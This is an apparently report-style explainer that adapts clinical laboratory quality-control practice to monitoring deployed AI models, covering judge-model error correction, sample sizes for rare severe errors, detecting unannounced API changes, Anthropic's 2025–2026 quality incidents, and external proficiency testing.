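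Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, found the same problem in hospitals. They interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in 2024. Some had worked with software that lets radiologists click a button to agree or disagree with the AI. One objected that people tend to click on the errors and ignore the normal cases: "that's not monitoring, that's alert reporting". Another pointed out that hospitals buy AI to save radiologists work, so asking for a click on every scan defeats the purpose.

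Ten of the 16 radiologists were not monitoring AI at all, mostly because their projects were still in early testing. The method the radiologists described most often was to go back through old scans and compare the AI's findings with the radiologists' reports by hand. Only one described using software to extract diagnoses from the reports. Others doubted that such software was accurate enough, since its errors would mix with those of the AI. The most frequent complaint was a lack of time and money, and one participant had done the work unpaid. Chow and colleagues had looked for radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so ordinary departments probably do less.

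Comparing AI findings with radiologists' reports measures agreement rather than accuracy, because the radiologist may be wrong. If the radiologist saw the AI's finding before writing the report, the two may also agree because the finding influenced the report. A fairer comparison would use reports that radiologists wrote without seeing the AI's output, at least for a random sample of scans.

Later outcomes can settle some of these disagreements, but they take time to arrive. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a model that predicts whether a cancer patient will visit the emergency department within 30 days. The hospital can't score a prediction until the 30 days are over, so in the meantime the team watches "leading indicators" of the model's condition. This approach is sensible because the team can use the indicators to decide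 where to look for problems before it has the outcomes it needs to check the predictions.

Outcomes can also mislead, because people act on the predictions. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a model that predicts the results of blood cultures, which doctors use to look for bacteria in the blood. The model is meant to reduce unnecessary cultures, but if doctors skip the culture whenever it predicts a negative result, the hospital never learns which of those predictions were wrong. If a sepsis alert prompts early treatment and the patient stays well, a correct alert can look like a false one. Most answers from a general language model have no later outcome in the records.

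### Correcting a judge model's count

A judge model can grade every answer on the day the model gives it, but it makes errors of its own. Suppose the true error rate is 2%, and the judge catches 80% of wrong answers and passes 95% of correct ones. In 10,000 answers, it would produce these counts:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
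| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 6.5% of answers, more than three times the true error rate, and three quarters of the flagged answers are correct. This happens because correct answers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

If the company knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can work backward to the true error rate. Let e be the true error rate, s the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and c the share of correct answers that it passes. The share of all answers it flags, f, is then

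f = s × e + (1 − c) × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives

e = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.015 / 0.75, which is 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models and gives a formula for the uncertainty of the result.

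The correction is very sensitive to s and c. Suppose the judge becomes slightly stricter and passes only 93% of correct answers. It now flags 8.46% of all answers. If the company still uses the old value of 95%, the corrected estimate is (0.0846 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 4.6%. The error rate seems to have more than doubled, although the model has not changed.

A more lenient judge is more dangerous because it can make a rising error rate look like an improvement on a chart of the estimates. If the judge starts to pass 97% of correct answers just as the model's true error rate doubles to 4%, it flags 6.08% of answers and the corrected estimate falls to 1.4%.

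### Controls for the judge

The judge is a measuring instrument, so it needs its own controls. As in Li's experiments, the company can regularly have the judge regrade a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. If the set has 500 correct answers, a judge that passes 95% of them flags about 25, and one that passes 93% flags about 35. If the judge usually flags the same 25, ten new flags are easy to notice. The set also needs wrong answers, to check that the judge still flags them.

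Replacing the judge requires new values of s and c, even if the new judge is supposed to be better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges of different sizes and versions on four datasets. Moving to the next larger Qwen3 model gave a robust improvement only from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters, and moving to the next MiniMax release never did. The paper also found that asking a judge several times and combining its verdicts helps little when its errors are correlated, much as repeating a biased blood test doesn't remove the bias.

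A fixed set of old answers has the same limitation as a processed control sample, because the judge may respond differently to new material. Yang and colleagues report that stronger judges still favor longer answers to some extent. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible judges were to 12 such biases. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 35.2 overall, while three models from 2025 scored between 10.2 and 12.3, so the problem had shrunk but not disappeared. If an update makes a model write longer answers, a judge with this bias may pass more of its errors, while its grades on the old, shorter answers stay the same.

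*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Fiedler had a judge grade two models' answers to biology exam questions and calculated s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. The same judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but when Fiedler applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same s and c for both models, the corrected estimates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Two versions of one product may differ less than Gemma and Qwen do, but a company would need to check.

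The judge's accuracy can also vary with the kind of answer, even for a single model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore proposes a version of its method that lets the judge's error rate differ between groups of answers. A hospital, for example, could use separate judge error rates for answers about drug doses and for general advice. It would then need enough human grades in each group.

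### Using fresh human grades

Another way to correct the judge's flag rate is prediction-powered inference. People grade a random sample of current answers, and the company calculates the judge's flag rate on that sample minus the error rate people found. It then subtracts this difference from the judge's flag rate on all answers. Suppose people grade 1,000 answers and find 22 errors, while the judge flags 68 of the same answers. The judge's rate is 4.6 percentage points too high. If it flags 6.5% of all answers, the corrected error rate is 1.9%.

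This method doesn't need s or c. It also has a tuned version, called PPI++, which starts from the human error rate on the sample and adjusts it only partly toward what the judge found:

estimate = human error rate on the sample + λ × (flag rate on all answers − flag rate on the sample)

Here λ is a weight that the company sets according to how well the judge's grades track the human ones. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human grades.

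*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the uncertainty of all three methods. These formulas give the number of human grades the example would need for an estimate within about 1 percentage point of the true 2%, with 95% confidence. The figures assume that people grade a random sample of answers and that the judge has graded enough answers that their number adds no uncertainty.

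| Method | Human grades needed |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone, no judge | About 750 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | About 3,400 |
| Prediction-powered inference | About 2,000 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | About 620 |

Two of the three corrections need more human grading than ignoring the judge would. The judge wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, which is more than the 2% error rate the company is trying to measure, so correcting for these false flags adds more uncertainty than the judge's information removes. The tuned version avoids this by giving the judge a weight of only about 0.24, but it saves just 18% of the human grading.

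A judge is more useful when errors are common. Lee and colleagues calculate when the Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the error rate more precisely than the same number of human grades alone. By their formula, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both correct and wrong answers improves precision only if the error rate is between about 6% and 94%. At an error rate of 2%, the judge would have to be right about 98% of the time.

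Experiments with real data support this. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. For all seven, human votes alone gave a more precise estimate than the correction did. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a judge did meet the condition. Chen and colleagues used three sets of Chatbot Arena votes with only 41 to 49 human labels each. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for the basic version and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to give much information. Preferences are harder to judge than facts, so a judge with reference documents should do better. In a more favorable example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 10 points, though the estimated accuracy is zero, so the interval can't extend below the estimate.

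The methods also fail in different circumstances. Suppose the company collects its human grades while the error rate is 2% and still uses them after the rate rises to 10%. If the judge's s and c haven't changed, it now flags 12.5% of answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction correctly gives (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 10%. Basic prediction-powered inference subtracts the old difference of 4.5 points and gives 8%. The tuned version gives only about 3.5%, because it gives more weight to the old human grades than to the judge's. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that such a shift biases prediction-powered inference but not Rogan–Gladen.

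If the judge changes and the model stays the same, prediction-powered inference works better. It remains correct with newly graded answers, while Rogan–Gladen with the old judge's sensitivity and specificity gives the misleading 4.6%. New grades would also correct Rogan–Gladen, but it would then have no advantage to offset its lower precision. Fiedler likewise found that PPI++ with separate human grades for each model was the most dependable option, though even this put Gemma 3 about 15 points ahead in biology instead of 4.8.

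For continuous monitoring, it therefore seems best to have people grade a small random sample every week. Fifty answers a week make 650 in a quarter, enough for the tuned method to reach the precision in the table. At two minutes each, grading them takes about 22 hours a quarter. The graders shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. Between quarterly estimates, the judge's daily flag rate can serve as an early warning, as long as its controls are stable.

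Human graders also make mistakes. If the true error rate is 2% and graders catch every error but also mark 1% of correct answers as wrong, the measured rate will be about 3%, whichever method the company uses. No statistical correction can remove this bias without a more reliable check on the answers, such as a second expert or a search for evidence.

### Rare but severe errors

When an AI's average error rate is 2%, most of the errors may be trivial. A hospital will care more about errors that could kill someone, such as a tenfold overdose, and it may want fewer than one in 10,000 answers to contain one. Showing that the rate is this low requires checking a very large number of answers.

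If the true rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 checks with no severe errors, the hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, staff need 30,000 checks with no severe errors. At two minutes each, these take 1,000 hours. If staff find one severe error, they need about 47,000 checks in total.

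A good model can easily fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of passing 30,000 checks without a severe error. Checks on nearly identical questions also provide less evidence than the formula assumes, since a model that handles one of them safely will probably handle the rest safely too.

The hospital can reduce the work by checking risky answers more often. Suppose only 5% of answers mention a drug dose, and severe errors can occur only in those. An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 is then 1 in 500 among the dose answers, and 1,500 checks of those answers without a severe error are enough. This works only if the hospital has identified every kind of dangerous answer. If the model can also do serious harm by telling someone with chest pain to wait until Monday, the 1,500 checks don't measure that risk.

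Checking risky answers more often also distorts the estimate of the overall error rate unless staff weight the results, as with the control set. Suppose that of 10,000 answers, 500 mention a dose and 9,500 do not. Staff check half of the dose answers and find 10 errors of any severity, then check one in 20 of the others and find 8. The raw error rate is 18 out of 725, or 2.5%. To correct it, staff count each error as 1 divided by the chance that its answer would be checked. Each error in a dose answer then counts as 2 and each of the others as 20, for a total of 180 errors, or 1.8% of the 10,000 answers. Chen and colleagues outline how to combine this weighting with a judge model's grades.

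The weights make the estimate sensitive to single errors in the sample of ordinary answers. One more error there would raise the estimate by 0.2 percentage points, so the hospital shouldn't make that sample too small.

A judge model can help find severe errors even when it is a poor way to count ordinary ones. Suppose the judge from the earlier example also catches 80% of severe errors. The hospital could have it grade 37,500 answers and have people check only the 6.5% it flags, or about 2,400. If they find no severe errors, the upper limit on the overall rate of severe errors is 3 / (0.8 × 37,500), or 1 in 10,000. The checking takes people about 80 hours instead of 1,000.

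This result assumes that the judge catches 80% of severe errors, which is hard to verify because the hospital has few real ones to test it on. Staff can plant errors by altering correct answers, for example by moving a decimal point, but these may be easier to spot than the model's own errors. If the judge catches 80% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, the correct upper limit is 1 in 5,000. The random checks avoid this problem, but at 100 a day they take 300 days, and their results can be meaningfully added together only if the system stays the same throughout.

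## Catching unannounced changes to the model or its software

Laboratory staff know when they start a new lot (batch) of reagent because the lot number is on the box. A company that buys AI as a service may get no such sign, because the supplier can change the model, its standing instructions or the machines that run it without changing the product's name.

### How a laboratory accepts a new reagent lot

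A new lot of reagent can give different results because its ingredients differ, it spoiled during shipping, or the manufacturer calibrated it incorrectly. The manufacturer tests each lot before selling it, but according to the *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change Implementation Guide* from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), the laboratory still has to verify it.

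*User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change* (Johansen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) describes the full procedure. The laboratory first decides how large a difference between lots would matter medically. It can derive this "critical difference" from the total allowable error, as MLO's *QC practices that prevent inaccurate results from reagent lot variances* explains. Staff then test the same patient samples with the old and new lots. They don't rely on control samples because those can stay steady while patients' results shift, as in the creatinine case in Nanjing.

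Suppose a glucose analyzer has an SD of 2 mg/dL, and the laboratory decides that a difference of 6 mg/dL between lots would matter. In an example with the same proportions from Johansen and colleagues, staff test three patient samples with each lot. They reject the new lot if the average difference exceeds 60% of this critical difference, here 3.6 mg/dL. The limit is below 6 because chance can make a real difference look smaller than it is. A lot that truly differs by 6 mg/dL has a 93% chance of being rejected, compared with about 3% for a lot that doesn't differ.

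If the lot fails, staff investigate. If it passes but the control samples now give different values, they set new targets for the controls and start using the lot.

The creatinine test needs two reagents, and Chen and colleagues found the faulty one by replacing each separately. Using the new version of only the first reagent gave high results, while using the new version of only the second changed the results very little.

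One limitation that Johansen and colleagues list is that the procedure can miss long-term trends. If each of five lots reads 2 mg/dL higher than the one before, each will probably pass, but patients' results end up 10 mg/dL too high. Small changes from successive AI updates could add up in the same way, so it makes sense to compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous one.

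### Detecting a change from a single token

Companies usually connect their software to a language model through an application programming interface (API), using an address for that model called an endpoint. The provider may retrain the model behind the endpoint, switch to different hardware or store the parameters less precisely to save money. Someone may also change the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. The system prompt for the version of Grok on the social network X was changed in this way three times in 2025. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

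Chauvin and colleagues developed a very cheap way to detect such changes from token probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. These logarithms contain more information than the answer alone, because a token's probability can fall from 60% to 55% while the model still usually picks it.

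The method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token. The log probabilities vary a little between identical requests, partly because the provider processes each request together with other users' requests, so the method collects two sets of replies at different times and compares each token's average log probability. If a token's average is −0.51 in the first set and −0.60 in the second, the difference is 0.09. The test statistic is the mean of these differences over all returned tokens.

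A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the result. It pools the replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the statistic. If only 2 of 1,000 random splits give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.002 and the endpoint has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models, with alterations ranging from a single step of further training to removing large parts of the model. They measured the method's performance by the AUC, which is 1 for a test that always separates changed from unchanged models and 0.5 for guessing.

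| What the test compares | AUC | Cost per year of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Longer answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the clearest advantage over the algebra questions is the price.

They then checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, using a stricter rule than the permutation test. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and flagged a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 SD above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 7 providers, or nearly one per endpoint per year, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

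Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models may be less stable than customers expect, because the company that hosts them chooses the software and hardware. Most of the endpoints probably served open-weight models, so the count doesn't show that these change more often than others.

No provider confirmed a change. Chauvin and colleagues asked four of them about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 detections could be false alarms, and the strict threshold probably missed many small changes.

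The method works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. A provider could also evade detection by recognizing the "x" requests and sending them to an unchanged model.

### Two methods that need only the answers

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid log probabilities by using "border inputs", for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks among likely tokens, to its minimum, so the model normally gives the same first token every time. On a border input it switches between the two tied tokens, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

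The method finds border inputs by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that get different replies. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints tested. Later checks cost about a thirtieth as much as with the next best method that uses only the model's replies. The method was tested on 131 endpoints.

However, customers can't always set the temperature. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, removed the setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. Requests that include the setting now return an error, so border inputs can't work as designed with that version.

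In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) send 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Together, these lists form a fingerprint, which a permutation test compares with an earlier one. E-values combine the evidence from successive fingerprints.

In controlled tests, the system detected four kinds of change at the next hourly fingerprint, including a new model version and less precise parameters. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Parasail's confirmation makes this better evidence than an unexplained alarm, but it is a single case.

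All three methods can show that something changed, but not whether the change is harmful. A reagent comparison, by contrast, has a limit based on what matters to patients. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change in how the provider labeled tokens, since the probabilities stayed the same. A change that damages only answers about children's drug doses, on the other hand, might barely affect the reply to "x". A company should therefore run its control set after an alarm, and shouldn't take the lack of an alarm as proof that the answers are still accurate.

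### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Two incidents at Anthropic are examples of such faults. The company described the first in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). Three bugs in the systems that run the models overlapped in August and September 2025.

The first began on August 5, when some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic greatly increased the share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

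The second bug began on August 25 with a wrong setting on some servers. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code. The third began on August 25 or 26, when new code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip. The fault sometimes made the system discard the most likely token. An older workaround had hidden the fault until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause.

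The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by late August, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, and that some suspected Anthropic had secretly changed its models. Anthropic thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for reports that helped it isolate the bugs. It began deploying fixes on September 2 and finished on September 18.

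McAllister explains that Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug had different symptoms, and nobody immediately connected the jump in complaints on August 29 with that day's traffic change.

Afterward, Anthropic made its tests more sensitive and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty token selection with an exact calculation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who objected that the company seemed to lack automated tests of individual pieces of code and was relying even more on overall evaluations.

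### Three product changes in 2026

The second incident involved Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the software around the model.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which sets how long the model thinks before answering, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It announced the change within the program, and its tests had shown only slightly worse results. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

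On March 26 Anthropic released an update meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude lost the reasoning behind its earlier actions and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between steps to 25 words and most final answers to 100. This made the model worse at programming, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

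Users had complained since early March, but Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. The deletion bug got past code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and trial use by employees. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it when staff tried to reproduce it. The word limits passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests while removing lines of the prompt one at a time, much as Chen and colleagues had swapped reagents. One of these tests showed a 3% drop.

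Anthropic now wants more of its employees to use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to run broad tests on every change to the system prompt, and to release changes more slowly if they might make the model less capable.

### Which laboratory practices would have caught these faults

Nobody has replayed the six faults against a laboratory-style program, so the matches here are judgments based on Anthropic's descriptions.

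| Fault | Likely to catch it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | A control set run on the live service, once the fault was common | Tests before release |
| Stray characters | Statistics on live answers | Tests before release |
| Discarded tokens | A comparison of old and new code on the machines that serve customers | The same comparison on other machines |
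| Lower reasoning effort | An old–new comparison, with a limit agreed with users | Checks on the API |
| Deleted reasoning | Statistics on live sessions, or control cases with an idle hour | A control set of single questions; checks on the API |
| Word limits | A large old–new comparison | A small daily control set; checks on the API |

A daily check could have caught the wrong-server bug only once the bug affected enough requests. The company in the earlier example asks 400 fresh questions a day, usually gets 8 errors and investigates at 17. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, only about 3 of its questions would have reached the wrong server, too few to cause an alarm even if all of them failed. At 16%, about 64 would have, and if a fifth of those failed as a result, the error count would have risen to about 20. However, users tended to stay on whichever type of server, right or wrong,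 received their first request, so the company would need to start a new session for each question.

Stray characters would have been the easiest to catch, because software can count English answers that contain Thai letters without knowing whether the answers are correct. Such a count is the AI equivalent of patient-based quality control.

The compiler fault was harder to catch because whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. A test in an artificial setting could pass while customers' requests failed, like a control sample that isn't commutable.

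In 2026 the API worked normally. A company that checked it every hour with log probabilities, border inputs or fingerprints would have found no problem, even if its programmers were having trouble with Claude Code all day. To catch such problems, checks have to go through the product that people use.

The tracker in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* runs 50 programming tasks a day directly in Claude Code. With 50 tasks, the success rate has to change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant, and with 1,400 tasks by 2.3 points. If the word limits lowered the success rate by 3 points, the tracker would need more than 800 tasks, or over two weeks, to detect the drop, but Anthropic removed the limits after four days.

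Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, did something closer to patient-based monitoring. She analyzed 6,852 session files and found that the model had become more likely to edit code without researching it first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, though the symptoms she described are consistent with it. Such statistics can detect faults that nobody thought to write a test case for, such as the deleted reasoning.

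The lower reasoning effort was a different kind of failure, because Anthropic had compared the old and new settings, seen a small decline and accepted it. It might have avoided a month of complaints by first asking programmers whether the decline was acceptable, as a laboratory director should ask doctors.

### What to do before and after an update

A hospital that uses a language model should start by pinning the version, which means requesting a specific dated model instead of the newest one. This prevents a new model from appearing under the old name, but it doesn't prevent faults like Anthropic's in 2025, when customers who requested Sonnet 4 got that model from the wrong server.

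With each answer, the hospital should also log the components that produced it: the model version, system prompt, settings, search index and version of the surrounding software. When the error rate rises, staff can then see what changed that day and restore the earlier components one at a time. The supplier of a finished product may not reveal all of these details. InfoQ quotes one commenter's request: "At least tell users when the system prompt has changed."

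Before an update, staff run the old and new versions in parallel on the control set and on recent real questions, with a rejection limit chosen beforehand. This takes far more cases than a reagent comparison. For glucose, three samples were enough because each one gives a precise measurement instead of a right or wrong answer. Suppose a rise of 3 percentage points in the error rate would matter, and the two versions differ in correctness on 5% of questions. With the limit again at 60% of the critical difference, or 1.8 points, the hospital needs about 750 questions for a 93% chance of rejecting a version that is 3 points worse. With only 200 questions, that chance falls to just under 80%, and the hospital would also reject about 13% of versions that are no worse.

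Once the new version is in use, staff rerun the control set through the live system, since a model that did well in testing may be deployed with different settings. They also recalculate the alarm limits, for the same reason a laboratory sets new control targets. Staff should also rerun the control set after any change to the prompt, the search index or the software, even if the model is the same.

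The contract should require the supplier to give notice of planned changes to any of these components, with enough time to run both versions. It should also require the supplier to report faults it discovers later, because it can't give advance notice of bugs it doesn't know about.

### When the supplier withdraws the old version

A laboratory that rejects a new reagent lot can keep using the old one until it runs out, but a user who rejects a new model can keep using the old one only until the supplier retires it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it retired the model on November 30. DigitalOcean, which hosts other companies' models, gives 14 days' notice.

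Grading 750 answers from each of the two versions takes 50 hours at two minutes per answer. This is manageable in 60 days but difficult in 14, especially if the new version fails and the hospital has to test another. If no replacement passes in time, the hospital must accept a worse model or go back to working without one. It can reduce this risk by testing a second supplier's model in advance.

Before the old version becomes unavailable, staff should save its answers to the control set and to a sample of real questions. Reviewers can later grade these mixed with a newer model's answers, without knowing which are which, so that a change in their standards doesn't look like a change in the model. But staff won't be able to ask the old version anything new, so if users start asking about a new drug, there will be no old answers to compare.

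The hospital can avoid the deadline by running a copy of an open-weight model on its own machines. It then has to maintain those machines and check its own software updates, which can introduce the same kinds of faults.

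## Testing by an outside body

A hospital that writes its own test cases can build its own mistakes into them. If its pharmacists misread a guideline, a model that repeats the misreading will pass their checks. Laboratories guard against this with proficiency testing, in which an outside body supplies the samples and grades the results. The closest equivalents for AI so far are a British test for people who read mammograms and a series of public audits of chatbots.

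### The rules under CLIA

CLIA requires proficiency testing for most of the common tests but exempts the simplest ones. The current federal rules are in eCFR's *Part 493—Laboratory Requirements*. For glucose and other routine chemistry tests, a program must send each laboratory at least five samples at least three times a year. A laboratory passes a round if at least 80% of its results are acceptable, so it can get one of the five wrong. For some blood bank tests, a laboratory fails the round if it gets one answer wrong. A laboratory that doesn't return its results on time scores zero.

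A laboratory that fails one round must correct the problem and document the correction. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, CMS can suspend or limit its certificate or stop its Medicare payments. The first time a laboratory fails this way, CMS may order training or technical help instead, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has a poor record, or it can't show that it has acted on the problem. A suspended laboratory must wait at least six months and pass two consecutive rounds before CMS will consider reinstating it.

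Five samples are too few to estimate an error rate. Suppose 30% of a laboratory's glucose results are outside the limit and the errors are independent. The laboratory has a 53% chance of passing any one round, and a 54% chance of failing no more than one round in a year. The test is better at detecting a bad calibration, which tends to push all five results in the same direction.

The rules also require the staff who normally do the test to run the samples alongside patients' samples, and the same number of times. Both the person who ran them and the laboratory director sign a statement confirming this. Laboratories may not discuss their results with one another before the deadline or send a sample to another laboratory, even if they would normally send a patient's sample there for a second test. A laboratory that intentionally sends a sample to another can lose its certificate for at least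 a year.

### Grading the answers

For a measurement such as glucose, the program needs a target value. This can come from a reference method, which is highly accurate but usually too slow for routine work, or from the mean of all participants' results after removing outliers. If there is no reference method, the program can use the mean of a peer group, meaning laboratories with similar instruments, methods and reagents.

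The choice of target value can decide whether a laboratory passes. Analyzer A from the first example reads 10% high, so it reports 110 for a sample whose true value is 100. If the target is the true value, the 8% limit allows results from 92 to 108, and the laboratory fails. But if the target is the peer group's mean and every analyzer of that model reads 10% high, the target is 110 and the limits are about 101 to 119. The laboratory then passes, even though its patients still get results that are 10% too high.

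Testing programs compare each laboratory with a peer group that uses the same equipment because processed samples are often not commutable, meaning they don't behave like fresh blood. An analyzer may read 10% high on the program's material and be correct on fresh blood, so grading it against the true value would be unfair. Comparing peers doesn't show whether a high reading comes from the material or the analyzer, but it does show whether one laboratory differs from the others. The rules don't allow a program to divide peer groups by reagent lot, which is sensible because laboratories that share a bad lot would otherwise set the target for one another.

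Some of the scoring rules would suit language models with little change. In bacteriology, a laboratory that identifies the right organism but also reports one that isn't there gets only 50% for that sample, so it can't gain by listing every likely organism. A similar rule would stop a model from improving its score by adding extra guesses to its answers.

The test for people who read Pap smears scores errors by severity. Each person classifies a set of slides, usually ten. A correct answer earns 10 points, and calling a cancer normal loses 5. Someone who misses one cancer and gets the other nine slides right therefore scores 85, which is below the pass mark of 90. A test of AI drug advice could be scored the same way, so that a model that recommends a single tenfold overdose fails even if all its other answers are right.

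### Special treatment of test samples

Laboratory staff know which samples come from the testing program, and they have a strong reason to take extra care with them. To test laboratories without their knowledge, Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, had methadone clinics send prepared urine samples to 13 laboratories as if they came from patients. Individual laboratories missed between 19% and 100% of the samples that contained amphetamines. The laboratories did better on samples they knew were part of an evaluation.

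This study is old and predates the present rules on handling samples, so it is poor evidence of how common special treatment is now. But a signed statement is hard to verify, and a blind sample avoids the problem. US regulators make only limited use of this idea. Proficiency programs for Pap smears must provide both announced and unannounced on-site testing. For tests without a suitable proficiency program, New York's Wadsworth Center requires laboratories to verify accuracy twice a year and lists blind testing of materials with known values as one way to do so.

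### Giving a radiologists' test to AI

The UK's National Health Service uses a scheme called PERFORMS to test the people who read its screening mammograms. Each round has 60 difficult cases, with a much higher share of cancers than in ordinary screening. Biopsies confirm the cancers, and three years of normal follow-up confirm most of the cases without cancer. The scheme's organizers published the first results for a commercial AI system in 2023.

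Taib, Partridge and colleagues reported a larger test in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025). They gave one version of the program Lunit Insight MMG all 600 cases from ten rounds and compared it with 1,258 human readers who had taken the same rounds between 2012 and 2023.

| | Average reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breasts with cancer correctly recalled | 87.5% | 88.7% |
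| Cancers recalled and marked in the right place | 83.2% | 87.5% |
| Breasts without cancer correctly cleared | 79.2% | 87.4% |

The test in the second row is stricter, because a reader can recall the correct breast while pointing to harmless tissue. Someone testing a language model could similarly check whether the document it cites supports its answer.

Lunit funded the work but had no part in producing it, and the program had not been trained on the cases. The comparison may somewhat overstate the AI's performance relative to human readers. Readers who know that a test set contains many cancers may recall more women than they would in their daily work, which lowers their score on healthy breasts, whereas the program applies the same threshold everywhere.

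The same group also ran two consecutive versions of the program on the 600 cases. The newer one correctly cleared 88.2% of breasts without cancer, compared with 87.4% for the older one, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. A hospital needs this check before an update, and it required no new patients or years of follow-up. It could still miss a small decline. Taib and colleagues planned their comparison with human readers around a large difference, equivalent to a program missing about 28% or 3% of cancers when the average reader misses 10%.

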